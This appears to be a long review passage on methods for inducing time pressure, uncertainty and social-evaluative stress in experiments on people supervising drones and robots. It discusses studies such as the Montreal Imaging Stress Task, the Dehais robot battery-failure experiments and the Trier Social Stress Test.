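People seem to find simultaneous events more demanding. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), online participants rated the workload of monitoring several drones in four scenarios. Median scores were 86 and 84.5 in the two scenarios where several events happened at once, and 66 and 72.5 in the other two. Participants also rated mental demand, time pressure and effort higher in the simultaneous scenarios. But in these scenarios at least one drone failed to respond correctly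 and participants had more explanations to read, so timing was not the only difference.

### How people adapt to shorter deadlines

The time required can also change during an experiment, because people under pressure speed up. In *A model of human response to workload stress*, Lemay, Layton and Townsend measured how long each person took to do a standard task, then cut the time allowed to 80, 60, 50, 40 and 30 per cent of that baseline. People could shorten the time they spent on each subtask by at most 20 per cent.

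At a deadline of 80 per cent, a person working at the usual pace has a ratio of 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25, but taking 20 per cent less time lowers it to 0.8 ÷ 0.8 = 1.0. With the same time saving, the ratio is 1.33 at a deadline of 60 per cent and 2.67 at 30 per cent. A mild deadline may therefore make people work harder without reducing the amount they finish, while a severe one forces them to give something up.

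People can also go faster by being less careful. In *Understanding the causes of adapting and failing to adapt to time pressure*, Palada, Neal and colleagues had people classify several objects at once. They varied the number and complexity of the objects in one experiment and the deadline in another, and used a mathematical model of choices and response times to distinguish three adaptations: processing information faster through effort or arousal, deciding on less evidence, and leaning towards one answer. A supervisor may meet every deadline by approving drone routes after barely looking at them, so researchers need to record errors as well as speed.

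Summers (2020), who studied managers, predicted that they would cope with time pressure by attending only to important information, working faster, relying on intuition, or challenging or ignoring the deadline. Most experiments don't let participants challenge the deadline, but a real supervisor might be able to remove the pressure by telling a drone to circle for five minutes. An experiment that forbids this may therefore overstate how often supervisors fail.

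### Deadlines, countdowns, pace and alarms

An experimenter can increase time pressure directly by making requests expire sooner, sending them more often, or speeding up the vehicles so that each one needs a decision earlier. Faster events also make people press more keys and move their eyes more, which affects heart, skin and eye measurements even if the person feels no pressure. Shortening the deadline while keeping the number of events the same avoids some of this problem.

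A visible countdown makes the person aware of the ratio of time needed to time available, without changing it. The Firefighter Robot Game, a simulated mission, has a countdown, and AeroStim has an energy bar that runs down. A countdown may make people hurry or worry, or it may help them plan. It can also take attention away from the drones.

Alarms can produce arousal before the person has thought about the deadline. The skin responds to almost any sudden sound, so a stronger skin response after an alarm does not show that the person felt short of time. An experimenter can check whether the deadline contributed to the response by playing the same sounds in a condition without one.

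### Limits that adapt to the person

A fixed deadline may be impossible for one participant and easy for another because people work at different speeds. The Montreal Imaging Stress Task avoids this problem by basing the time limit on each person's own speed. Researchers in Montreal designed it to produce stress inside a brain scanner. Participants solve arithmetic problems with single-digit answers, such as 3 × 12 − 29, and choose each answer on an on-screen dial.

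Participants first practise without a time limit while the program measures their average time. *Inflexible Orbitofrontal Cortex Functional Connectivity From Rest to Acute Stress* describes a version in which the limit starts 10 per cent below that average. After three correct answers in a row, the program resets the limit to 10 per cent below the average time for those three answers. In the original version, the program lengthens the limit by 10 per cent after three wrong answers in a row.

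For example, someone who averages 10 seconds in practice starts with a limit of 9 seconds. If she then solves three problems in an average of 8 seconds each, the limit drops to 7.2 seconds. If she fails the next three, it rises to about 7.9. Working faster helps only briefly, because the limit then drops again. The program keeps success rates between about 20 and 45 per cent, so quick and slow participants fail about equally often.

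The standard task also includes social judgement. The screen shows the participant doing worse than an invented average, and the experimenter asks for better results. *The effects of voice content on stress reactivity* explains that the task relies on deception, because participants don't know that the program adjusts it to make them fail. The researchers tell them afterwards.

*Stressor-Specific Sex Differences in Amygdala–Frontal Cortex Networks* used a version without negative social feedback or comparison with other people. The program still kept the success rate at 20 to 45 per cent by making the problems harder and shortening the time limit, so participants failed more than half of the problems and saw that they had failed. In the original control condition, people solve equally hard problems without a time limit and get about 90 per cent right. Any difference between the conditions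 could therefore come from failure as well as time pressure. A control condition with equally frequent failure but no time limit would help to separate the two.

Versions of the task also differ in how they apply pressure. In *Fragile Mentalizing*, an online experiment, participants solved ten practice problems and then saw a countdown timer set from their practice times. *COMT Val158Met Genotype Selectively Alters Prefrontal [18F]Fallypride Displacement* used a tone that rose in pitch to signal the end of the time allowed. *Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging-Based Analysis of Functional Connectivity in Chronic Stress* gave everyone three seconds per problem. With that fixed limit, the ratio of time needed to time allowed is 0.67 for a person who needs two seconds and 1.33 for a person who needs four, so this version loses the main advantage of the original.

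An adaptive time limit would be harder to hide in a drone mission than in an arithmetic task. Arithmetic problems have no natural deadline, but a supervisor expects a drone's deadlines to depend on its fuel, speed and distance. If requests expire sooner whenever she does well, she may notice and stop taking the mission seriously. An experimenter could instead measure each person's speed during practice and choose a fixed schedule of events to suit it.

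### A two-minute induction with a moving target

In *Designing Task-Induced Arousal*, Frederiksen (2026) combined several of these methods in a procedure that people can do while holding a device or robot. Twenty-six people aged 10 to 44 took part, and the analysis covered the 22 with complete recordings. Participants held a small device with pressure sensors and skin electrodes and squeezed it whenever a glowing point on a screen passed through a target.

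All participants completed a calm condition, then the induction, then a second calm condition. Each calm condition lasted one minute, with a steady point and relaxing background sound. The induction lasted two minutes, during which the point sped up evenly to about 2.6 times its starting pace. By the end, it reached the target about 2.6 times as often and stayed inside for about 38 per cent as long. A large red timer counted down from two minutes, sounds marked 60, 30 and 10 seconds remaining, and the display flashed for the last 30 seconds.

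Meanwhile, participants used their other hand to guide a metal loop along a bent wire track, with about 6 millimetres of clearance on each side. If the loop touched the wire, a loud buzzer sounded and they had to start again. Nobody completed the wire task.

After each condition, participants rated their workload and feelings on scales that Frederiksen reports as 1 to 7. In this version of the NASA-TLX, a high performance rating means success.

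| Average rating | First calm condition | Induction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 1.82 | 5.95 | +4.13 |
| Temporal demand | 1.45 | 5.64 | +4.19 |
| Effort | 2.18 | 6.27 | +4.09 |
| Frustration | 1.77 | 4.50 | +2.73 |
| Performance | 6.14 | 2.45 | −3.69 |
| Arousal | 4.32 | 6.68 | +2.36 |
| Pleasantness | 6.82 | 5.45 | −1.37 |

The drop in pleasantness had a p-value of 0.005, and all the other changes had p-values below 0.001. In the final calm condition, arousal fell again and pleasantness rose.

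Brief skin responses came more often during the induction than in either calm condition (p = 0.030). Their rate rose across the four half-minute periods of the induction (p < 0.001), although Frederiksen does not state the average number per minute. The responses did not get larger. Average grip pressure did not change, but grip became more variable (p = 0.036) and participants released the device faster (p < 0.001). In an analysis Frederiksen calls exploratory, participants who reported a larger rise in mental demand tended to show a steeper rise in the rate of skin responses, with a correlation of 0.54.

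Some of these changes may come from the movements the task required. When points arrive 2.6 times as often, people squeeze and release more often and more quickly, whether or not they feel stressed. The skin electrodes were in the same device, so the extra squeezing may also have disturbed their signal. Frederiksen avoided the overall level of skin conductance because grip and movement affect it, but repeated squeezes can also create short peaks. The buzzer could trigger skin responses too.

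### Challenge or distress?

Frederiksen argues that the procedure produces challenge rather than distress. People felt activated and worked hard, but on average they rated the experience above the middle of the pleasantness scale. Frederiksen sensibly concludes that researchers should not use the procedure to validate software that claims to detect fear, anxiety or distress.

The argument depends on where the middle of the scale is, and the published figures do not fit a 1 to 7 scale. When ratings have to stay between two limits, their average restricts how widely they can spread. The largest possible standard deviation, a measure of that spread, is:

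√[(maximum − average) × (average − minimum) × n ÷ (n − 1)]

where n is the number of people. For arousal during the induction, the average was 6.68 and n was 22, so the standard deviation could not exceed about 1.38. Frederiksen reports 1.84. For pleasantness in the first calm condition, the average was 6.82, which allows at most about 1.05, and the reported figure is 1.68. An average so close to 7 means that nearly everyone chose 7, which leaves little room for variation.

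The most likely explanation is that participants used a nine-point scale, which is common for the Self-Assessment Manikin, though the table may instead contain errors. The middle of a nine-point scale is 5 rather than 4, so the average pleasantness of 5.45 would be barely above it. With 22 people and the reported standard deviation of 1.92, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 4.6 to 6.3, which includes 5, so the data would not show that the average was above the middle. Many participants would probably have rated the experience as unpleasant.

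Even a rating above the middle would not show that participants were in a challenge state. People enter that state when they believe they can meet a demand, and Frederiksen's participants rated their own performance poorly and repeatedly failed the wire task. They may have enjoyed the game despite failing, since little depended on it. The distress scale of the DSSQ would test for challenge more directly. Measurements of blood flow and blood-vessel resistance would too, but Frederiksen's only bodily measure of arousal was skin conductance.

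The experiment does not isolate time pressure. Besides requiring faster squeezing, the induction added a second manual task, a countdown, alarms and a buzzer, removed the relaxing sound, and lasted twice as long as the calm conditions. Ratings of mental demand, temporal demand and effort all rose by about the same amount, so they don't show which change mattered most. An experimenter could find out by testing a steady and an accelerating target, each with and without the wire task, while keeping the sounds and duration the same in all four conditions. To separate time pressure from the extra squeezing, she could also keep the target's pace steady and shorten only the time allowed for each response.

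## Creating uncertainty about the system and the mission

Experimenters can also strain a supervisor by hiding information or making outcomes partly random, without adding tasks or cutting the time available. This still adds work, because people who are unsure look at the display more often, check more and take longer to decide. To isolate the effect of uncertainty, an experimenter needs a comparison condition with the same events and required actions, in which participants know what to expect.

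### Four things to make uncertain

Experimenters can create uncertainty by hiding when an event will occur. Researchers did this with electric shocks in *Threat of shock promotes passive avoidance, but not active avoidance* (2021). Participants saw a blue background during safe blocks of trials and a red one during blocks that contained exactly one shock. The shock came on either the 12th or the 28th trial, whatever the participant did. Similarly, a drone mission could have one drone lose its link for 20 seconds in either the third or the seventh minute. In a comparison mission, an on-screen clock would show when the link will fail. Both missions would have the same number and length of failures and require the same response from the supervisor.

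The meaning of a signal can also be uncertain. In *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty* (2024), military personnel used clear or unclear camouflage patterns to judge whether figures in a virtual environment were friends or foes. A drone mission might use thermal pictures of people and deer, with or without haze, while keeping the number of pictures, the viewing time and the answer buttons the same. But haze also adds perceptual work by making the pictures harder to see.

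An experimenter can create uncertainty by keeping a signal easy to read but changing how reliably it predicts trouble. Suppose a drone shows an amber or a blue light before each leg of its route. In the predictable mission, engine trouble follows nine in ten amber lights and one in ten blue lights. In the uncertain mission, it follows half of the lights of each colour. If both colours appear equally often, engine trouble occurs on half of the legs in both missions.

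An experimenter can make people unsure whether the automation is right by adding software that recommends an answer for each picture and is correct either 60 or 90 per cent of the time. The pictures, the number of recommendations and the clicks needed to accept or change one stay the same. However, the less reliable software also leaves more mistakes to catch. A stricter comparison uses software that is correct 70 per cent of the time in both conditions and, in one condition only, marks the recommendations likely to be wrong. Unreliable software does not always create uncertainty, because a person who knows that it is always wrong about a yes-or-no question can choose the opposite answer.

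Finally, a supervisor may not know whether her own action will work. For example, a drone might carry out only seven in ten of her commands to fly around a storm. Most people would resend a failed command, which adds work. The experimenter can prevent this by allowing one command per storm, showing the result half a minute later and passing any failures to another operator. In the comparison condition, just as many commands fail, but a symbol shows her beforehand which ones will.

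### Predicting painful shocks

The odds for the amber and blue lights come from *Computations of uncertainty mediate acute stress responses in humans* (de Berker, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016). In the experiment, 45 people aged 19 to 35 each did 320 trials. On every trial they saw one of two rocks and predicted whether there was a snake under it. If there was, they received a painful shock to the left hand. A correct prediction earned five pence but did not prevent the shock. The researchers had set each person's current beforehand, at the border between the two highest ratings on a five-point pain scale.

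The two rocks' chances of hiding a snake were 90 and 10 per cent, 70 and 30 per cent, or 50 per cent each, and they changed without warning every 26 to 38 trials. Participants knew the odds would change but had to work out the current odds from experience. If the two rocks appear equally often, about half of the trials bring a shock whatever the odds, so greater uncertainty doesn't mean more pain.

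The simplest measure of uncertainty about a yes-or-no event is its variance:

Uncertainty = p × (1 − p)

where p is the probability of a shock. At p = 0.5 the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the highest possible value. At p = 0.9 it is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and at p = 0.1 it is also 0.09, because a person who expects no shock is as sure as one who expects a shock. At p = 0.7 it is 0.21. By this measure, software that is right 70 per cent of the time leaves a supervisor almost as uncertain as a coin toss would.

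In the experiment, p was the participant's estimate of the probability, which can differ from the true probability. Suppose someone believes a rock brings a shock 90 per cent of the time, and then no shock comes. In a simple learning model, she corrects her belief by a fixed share of the error. If that share is 0.2, her belief falls to 0.9 + 0.2 × (0 − 0.9) = 0.72, and her uncertainty rises from 0.09 to about 0.20.

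De Berker and colleagues found that a more flexible model fitted people's predictions better. In this model, people correct their beliefs faster when they are unsure of the current odds or think the odds are changing quickly. The researchers fitted the model to each participant and used it to calculate three kinds of uncertainty: the randomness that remains even when a person knows the odds, which is the p × (1 − p) measure; doubt about what the odds are; and doubt about how fast they change.

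Participants also rated their stress 65 times during the task. The researchers tested four predictors of these ratings, the three kinds of uncertainty plus surprise at recent outcomes, after allowing for the previous rating and the number of shocks since then. The p × (1 − p) measure predicted the ratings best, though not by a wide margin. The researchers estimated that it was the best predictor for about 41 per cent of people, compared with 25 per cent if the four were evenly split.

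When uncertainty was greater, pupils were wider (n = 22) and skin conductance was higher (n = 37). Both effects were small, with standardised coefficients of 0.11 for pupil size (p < 0.001) and 0.044 for skin conductance (p = 0.031). People whose stress ratings depended more on uncertainty also tended to show larger effects of uncertainty on pupil size (r = 0.52) and skin conductance (r = 0.38). Surprising outcomes had a separate effect on both measures.

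Mental effort may explain part of the pupil result, since pupils widen with effort and people took longest to decide when uncertainty was highest. But their pupils were already wider at the start of uncertain trials, which is harder to explain by the effort of deciding.

### What the shock adds

Uncertainty is stressful mainly when something bad could happen. In the snake task, the bad outcome was painful, unavoidable and about equally unpleasant for everyone. In a simulated mission, losing a drone may have no consequences for the participant, so the same uncertainty might make her curious rather than stressed.

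The friend-or-foe experiment compared a threat of shock with a harmless vibration. Heart rate during the friend-or-foe decisions was higher under threat of shock. Cortisol, a stress hormone, and alpha-amylase, an enzyme in saliva that tends to rise with arousal, did not differ between the conditions. Cortisol fell over the session, as it normally does during the morning. In the snake task, cortisol in the 20 people who gave saliva samples had risen above baseline 20 minutes after the first shocks (p = 0.028).

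In the friend-or-foe task, shocks followed mistakes, so if unclear camouflage causes more mistakes, it also causes more shocks. This makes the effect of uncertainty harder to isolate. Giving shocks regardless of performance solves this problem. Making them rare also helps, because each shock directly affects the heart and skin. The experiment with red and blue backgrounds gave each person only three shocks, so most of the threat trials measured anticipation alone.

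*Uncertain Drop vs. Socially Evaluated Cold Pressor* (2026) reports that people had stronger bodily responses to an uncertain drop than to putting a hand in very cold water while someone judged them. This suggests that uncertain events can be powerful stressors. But the drop and the cold water also feel different, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the response came from uncertainty.

People who supervise drones from a distance are physically safe, so a shock does not make a drone experiment more realistic. Supervisors are more likely to fear hurting someone else, losing the aircraft or taking the blame. Money is a milder substitute. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025), 73 students chose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for each of 150 missions and could earn a bonus of up to 30 Australian dollars. Mistakes could therefore cost them money, although missing out on a few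 dollars is unlikely to frighten them.

### Working with unreliable advice

In *Vigilance and Automation Dependence in Operation of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Wohleber et al., 2019), 131 students supervised four simulated drones for two hours. For each of 120 picture tasks, software recommended an answer that the student had to confirm or change. Students counted green diamonds on a map in half the tasks and, in the other half, checked whether the software had correctly marked enemy tanks, which looked much like friendly ones. The software was right about 60 per cent of the time for one group and 86.7 per cent for the other, so each student received about 48 wrong recommendations in the first group and 16 in the second.

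| Measure | 60% reliable | 86.7% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Average NASA-TLX score after the mission | 39.65 | 32.26 |
| Worry, from before to after | Rose by about half a standard deviation | No reliable change |
| Distress, from before to after | No reliable change | No reliable change |

The less reliable software raised workload (p = 0.013), but only by about seven points, far less than the average gap between low and high load in the MATB review. Unreliable advice also made students worry more but did not make them more distressed, so it did not produce stress in the usual sense. Both results may depend on the mission, which Wohleber and colleagues had deliberately made monotonous, and students in both groups became much less engaged. They had also trained for an hour with the same software, so they knew roughly how often to expect mistakes, though not when.

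It is unclear how much of the extra workload came from uncertainty and how much from checking. In the tank task, students accepted the software's recommendations less and less often during the mission, especially when it was unreliable. At first they agreed with it more often than its accuracy justified, but by the end they agreed less often than was justified. The amount of checking can therefore change during a mission even if the software's reliability is held constant.

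Handing work to automation may not lower workload. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested 17 military aviators on MATB-II with automation that was 70 or 90 per cent reliable. A 10 per cent increase in the use of automation was associated with a task score 1.06 points higher, but with no reliable change in rated workload (p = 0.957). Monitoring the automation may have taken up much of the capacity it freed. The aviators' trust ratings did not predict how much they used the automation, so an experimenter who wants to know whether unreliable automation made people check more needs to measure checking directly.

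*Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* (2025) describes a task in which participants oversee software that looks for troops in data from up to nine satellites. The software is right either 67 or 84 per cent of the time, but participants don't know these rates. For each satellite, they can accept the software's answer or open a review that shows three pieces of data and the software's confidence in its answer. Counting the reviews directly measures how often participants check the software. The researchers used the task to model trust, but a workload rating after each block would show whether less reliable software raises workload even when people review equally often.

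Researchers can also keep the automation's reliability constant and vary what people know about each recommendation. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use, but automation confidence information does not* (2024), people managing uncrewed vehicles received advice that was sometimes wrong. Showing them more of the basis for the advice made them better at telling good advice from bad and lowered their workload. Telling them how confident the automation was had no net benefit. The lower workload is consistent with the idea that uncertainty raises workload, but the extra information may also have made the task easier.

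*Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) varied the display instead. In that study, 18 people watched for hazards to ground and aerial vehicles, received information by sight, touch or both, and rated their workload with NASA-TLX. These comparisons cannot show how unreliable automation affects workload.

### A robot that overrides its operator

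Automation can also do something correct that the supervisor doesn't understand, which researchers call automation surprise. *Avoiding automation surprise* (Grindley, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) describes operators wondering what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next.

Dehais, Causse and colleagues (2012) produced such a surprise with a real robot in *Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions*. Thirteen French defence staff with experience operating robots supervised it from a closed room through a video feed and a control display. The robot drove itself to a search area and looked for a target. Each participant then took over with a joystick and steered the robot close enough to read a short message on each side of the target.

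During this task, the experimenter triggered a low-battery event, and the robot began driving back to base. Moving the joystick gave control back to the participant, but the robot set off again as soon as they let go. The battery icon turned orange with a "Low battery" message, the word "Supervised" flashed twice, and the mission label changed to "Back to base". All participants had practised this failure once and knew that they should let the robot leave.

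Only four of the 13 understood what was happening and let it go. The other nine kept trying to steer it back to the target, and said afterwards that they had not noticed any of the changes on the display. The eye recordings were consistent with this, as none of the nine looked at the battery icon during the 50 seconds available, while all four of the others did.

| During the battery failure | Kept steering (9 people) | Let the robot return (4 people) |
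|---|---|---|
| Heart rate above resting level, beats per minute | 16.77 | 3.21 |
| Share of viewing time spent on the video | 95.43% | 82.10% |
| Areas of the display looked at | 3.11 | 7.75 |

Dehais and colleagues interpret the higher heart rate as a sign of stress and mental effort. But the nine were still trying to regain control of the robot, while the four were no longer steering. Some of the difference in heart rate and viewing time therefore comes from what each group was doing. It is fairer to compare the nine before and after the failure, since they were already steering by hand before it. Their heart rate rose further after the failure, and they looked at fewer areas. Even this comparison is imperfect, because a robot that keeps driving away is harder to steer.

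Before anything went wrong, the four already had lower heart rates and scanned the display more widely than the others. The researchers suggest that such patterns might predict who will miss a failure, but this is only a hypothesis because one group had just four people.

### Attentional tunnelling

The nine participants showed attentional tunnelling, in which a person fixes on one task or display and misses important information elsewhere, including warnings. They also showed perseveration, which is continuing an activity after it has stopped being useful. One explanation is that stress narrows attention. Another is that people become more committed to a goal the longer they work towards it, and these participants were close to finishing.

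Tunnelling makes an additional warning useless if it appears where the operator isn't looking. Dehais, Causse and Tremblay (2011), in *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation*, tried removing the display that held people's attention. They used the same robot and battery failure, and randomly assigned 23 participants to two groups. In one group, the video disappeared for a second when the battery failed, and an explanation of the robot's behaviour took its place for three seconds. The video then returned with the explanation over it for another three seconds. Meanwhile, the robot stood still.

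With this help, all 11 participants noticed the failure and 10 let the robot return. The eleventh chose to carry on, believing enough power remained. In the group without help, eight of 12 kept steering. Average heart rate was 1.55 beats per minute above rest with help and 11.48 without. Participants with help spent 60 per cent of the time looking at the video, compared with 91 per cent for those without.

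Random assignment makes this better evidence than a comparison of people who noticed with people who didn't. But the help combined a blank video, an explanation and a stationary robot, and any of these could have made the difference. Blanking the video seems to have had an effect by itself, since nine of the 11 looked at another part of the display within that first second. The two experiments used nearly identical procedures and similar staff, and may share some participants, so they aren't two independent demonstrations of tunnelling.

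### One-time surprises and their after-effects

A failure can fully surprise a participant only once. After one battery failure, most people would watch the battery icon, so a second failure would test them in a different state of mind. Dehais and colleagues told participants about three other possible failures so that they would not expect this one in particular, but each participant still experienced only one conflict and so gave a single yes-or-no result. Nine of 13 persisted, so the true share among similar people could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 90 per cent.

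One solution is to use a different failure each time. Grindley and colleagues interviewed nine pilots, who recalled failures of air data sensors, a generator, an engine, a battery sensor, an inertial measurement unit and a radio link. An experimenter could simulate any of these. Participants who have seen two failures will probably expect a third, though, so researchers should analyse the first separately. Another option is to make the automation gradually worse. *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery* (2024) describes the Army's version of MATB, which allows this. Gradual changes give more measurements per person but also allow people time to adapt.

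Failures also change how much a supervisor trusts the automation, and therefore how much she checks it. If she receives 60 recommendations an hour, checks one in five and spends 10 seconds on each check, checking takes two minutes of the hour. If one bad mistake leads her to check them all, it takes ten minutes. Her workload stays higher long after the failure, even though the experimenter has changed nothing else. When each participant works with both reliable and unreliable automation, distrust can carry over from one condition to the next. Varying the order does not fully remove this problem, because distrust after bad automation may last longer than trust after good automation. Wohleber and colleagues avoided it by giving each student only one level of reliability.

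*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025) found that the same person was better at catching failures when their trust was higher. People were 1.36 times more likely to resolve a conflict that the automation had missed for each point by which their trust exceeded their own average. For each extra point of workload, they were 1.75 times less likely to resolve it. The effect of a failure can therefore depend on how busy the supervisor is when it happens.

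A failure also creates work, because someone has to find the cause and take over. An experimenter can separate the effect of this work from the effect of surprise by comparing an unexpected failure with a planned handover, announced a minute ahead, in which the supervisor steers the same robot over the same ground for the same length of time.

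## Creating stress through criticism and social judgement

Adding drones, shortening deadlines and hiding information all strain a supervisor by making the work harder, but hard work alone may not activate the body's whole stress response. Within seconds of a threat, adrenaline speeds up the heart and breathing. In a slower reaction, the brain signals the pituitary gland, which signals the adrenal glands to release cortisol. Cortisol raises blood sugar, which keeps energy available for longer. A supervisor may rate her workload near the top of the scale while her cortisol does not change.

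Dickerson and Kemeny (2004), in *Acute Stressors and Cortisol Responses*, argue that cortisol rises when something threatens a central goal, such as staying alive or keeping the respect of other people. The physiologist Hans Selye had argued in the 1950s that all stressors cause the same bodily reaction. By Dickerson and Kemeny's account, routing six drones alone in a quiet room may be exhausting without threatening a central goal, whereas failing at the same task in front of colleagues threatens the supervisor's standing.

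### The Trier Social Stress Test

The best-known way to produce this threat is the Trier Social Stress Test, which Kirschbaum, Pirke and Hellhammer published in 1993. *The Trier Social Stress Test as a paradigm* (Frisch, Häusser and Mojzisch, 2015) describes it as a mock job interview.

In the original version, the experimenter takes the participant into a room where three strangers sit at a table and a video camera is running. The experimenter explains that the participant is applying for a job and will have five minutes to persuade the panel that they are the right candidate. The participant gets ten minutes to prepare and may make notes, but cannot use them during the speech.

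The participant then stands in front of the panel and speaks. The panel members keep their faces neutral and give no encouragement. If the participant stops early, a panel member says there is time left and asks them to continue. If the participant stops again, the panel stays silent for about 20 seconds and then asks prepared questions.

After five minutes, the panel unexpectedly asks the participant to count down aloud from 1,022 in steps of 13, as quickly and accurately as possible. After every mistake, a panel member tells the participant to start again. The counting also lasts five minutes. Researchers collect saliva before the test and several times afterwards to track the rise and fall of cortisol.

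### Social judgement and lack of control

Dickerson and Kemeny combined the results of 208 laboratory studies, with 6,153 healthy adults in total, to find out which kinds of task raise cortisol. They expressed the change in each study as an effect size:

d = (average cortisol after the stressor started − average before) ÷ standard deviation before

For example, if cortisol averages 10 units before a task, with a standard deviation of 5, and 14 units afterwards, d is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. Across all the studies, d averaged 0.31 but varied greatly with the type of task.

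| Type of task | Studies | With social judgement | Uncontrollable | Average d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech plus a mental task such as arithmetic | 48 | 94% | 90% | 0.87 |
| Speech, interview or argument | 37 | 92% | 3% | 0.39 |
| Mental task only | 101 | 14% | 75% | 0.20 |
| Noise | 6 | 0% | 83% | −0.06 |
| Sad or frightening films, memories or music | 16 | 6% | 50% | −0.13 |

Dickerson and Kemeny counted a task as involving social judgement if someone other than the experimenter watched, if the performance was recorded, or if another person did better or might do better. They counted a task as uncontrollable if, whatever people did, they could not succeed or could not avoid something unpleasant. Impossible time limits, false reports of failure, harassment by the experimenter and inescapable noise all met this definition.

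Tasks with social judgement raised cortisol by an average d of 0.67, compared with 0.15 for tasks without it. Uncontrollable tasks averaged 0.52, and controllable tasks averaged 0.16. Among tasks that required people to perform, those that were uncontrollable and involved social judgement produced the largest rise (d = 0.92), while those that were only uncontrollable produced a smaller one (d = 0.32). Performance tasks with neither feature, such as solvable word puzzles without a time limit, did not reliably change cortisol (d = −0.08).

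A heavy workload may still raise cortisol. The definition of uncontrollability includes time limits that people cannot meet, so many overload conditions would count as uncontrollable. A supervisor who keeps losing targets because she cannot reach them in time may well release some cortisol, though probably less than if people were watching her fail.

The results also suggest that adding a second form of social judgement can strengthen a weak induction. Studies with two forms, such as an audience and a camera, had an average d of 0.86, compared with 0.23 for studies with one. Adding more uncontrollable elements made no reliable difference. An audience or a better-performing rival predicted larger responses than a recording did, so in a drone experiment, an observer in the room would probably induce more stress than a camera.

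Cortisol peaked 21 to 40 minutes after the stressor began, and average responses were larger in the afternoon (0.46) than in the morning (0.14), when cortisol is falling anyway. An experimenter who collects saliva straight after a ten-minute morning mission could easily miss a response.

The comparison is weakened because nobody assigned the 208 studies to their conditions at random. Most studies that combined a speech with a mental task involved both social judgement and uncontrollability, but these tasks also differ from the others in many other ways, including having to talk at length. When Dickerson and Kemeny accounted for the two features statistically, knowing that a study combined a speech with a mental task did not reliably improve their predictions (p = 0.11). The two features did improve the predictions after they accounted for the type of task. This supports their explanation,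 although the two features and the time of day together explained only 32 per cent of the variation between studies.

Later work partly confirms the account. *In Search of Integrated Specificity* (Miller, 2009) is a commentary on a newer meta-analysis by Denson and colleagues. Miller agreed with them that cortisol rose in response to threatening stressors, as in the earlier analysis, but doubted their broader claim that thoughts, emotions and bodily reactions form one coordinated response. An experimenter who measures a rise in cortisol therefore cannot assume that the participant also felt threatened or ashamed.

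Physical stress, like social judgement, can raise cortisol. In *Self-beneficial belief updating as a coping mechanism for stress-induced negative affect*, 29 people underwent social stress, 30 physical stress and 30 no stressor. Cortisol rose more in both stressed groups than in the unstressed group, with no reliable difference between the two stressed groups. This does not contradict Dickerson and Kemeny, who left physical stressors out of their analysis.

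Evidence from ordinary work is less encouraging. *Daily Negative Work Events and Employees' Physiological and Psychological Reactions* found no reliable association between cortisol and socially threatening events, such as problems with a supervisor or colleague, across five measurement occasions. Timing may partly explain this, since cortisol from a morning argument could have returned to normal by the end of the shift. Everyday conflict at work is also milder than ten minutes in front of a silent panel.

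Stress responses may also depend on who takes part. *Salivary cortisol reactivity to stress in pregnancy*, a 2026 review, found that only 13 of 33 studies reported a reliable cortisol response to a laboratory stressor in some or all of their pregnant participants.

### Criticism and overload in the same drone simulator

Few experiments have compared criticism and heavy demand in the same supervisory task. Matthews and colleagues did so in their drone experiment, using the Research Environment for Supervisory Control of Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicles (RESCHU), a simulator developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The supervisor sends odd-numbered drones to red targets and even-numbered drones to grey ones. Targets expire and hazards move, so she has to keep revising her plans.

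The two stressors, high task load and evaluative stress, came from an earlier experiment with the same kind of simulation, reported in *Executive Functioning Protects Against Stress In Uav Simulation* (Panganiban and Matthews, 2014). Matthews and colleagues credit that experiment with developing and validating both stressors, and cite it for their prediction that both would raise distress. The original validation therefore seems to have relied mainly on participants' reports of their feelings.

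Panganiban and Matthews were mainly interested in executive functioning, the mental abilities people use to control their attention and actions. Scores on tests of these abilities were more strongly related to how stressed people felt than to how well they performed. People who were good at resisting distractions and impulses seemed less prone to worry, distress and feelings of threat, but the researchers said the findings needed replication.

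The 2019 experiment used these settings:

| Setting | Calm trials | Criticism | Heavy demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Targets on the map | 14 | 14 | 18 |
| Hazards on the map | 9 | 9 | 14 |
| Time before a target expires | 60 seconds | 60 seconds | 45 seconds |
| Messages about performance | None | Every 30 seconds | None |
| Length | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |

About two-thirds of the messages were critical, such as "You are not meeting expectations", and the rest were neutral, such as "You are performing adequately". Each student received one message every 30 seconds, or about 20 in total. Some students received the criticism before the heavy demand and others after it.

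After each trial, students completed the NASA-TLX and the DSSQ. The table shows effect sizes as partial eta squared. One column compares stressful with calm trials, and the last shows how much the effect of stress depended on the type of stressor. A dash means no reliable effect.

| Measure | Under criticism | Under heavy demand | Stressful versus calm | Dependence on stressor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
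| Distress | Rose | Rose more | 0.340 | 0.295 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | Rose | Rose more | 0.294 | 0.296 |
| Task engagement | Fell | Rose slightly | – | 0.202 |
| Worry | No reliable change | No reliable change | – | – |
| Heart rate | No reliable change | No reliable change | – | – |
| Heart rate variability | Rose | Rose | 0.163 | – |
| Beta power in the EEG | Rose | Rose | 0.203 | – |
| Gamma power in the EEG | Rose | Rose | 0.221 | – |
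| Speed of blood flow in the brain | Lowest of all trials | Higher than under criticism | 0.097 | 0.082 |

Matthews and colleagues predicted that both stressors would raise distress and fast brain activity, that heavy demand would raise workload more than criticism would, and that criticism would raise worry more. All but the last prediction held. The differences in engagement and blood flow suggest that criticism discouraged students, while the harder mission kept them involved.

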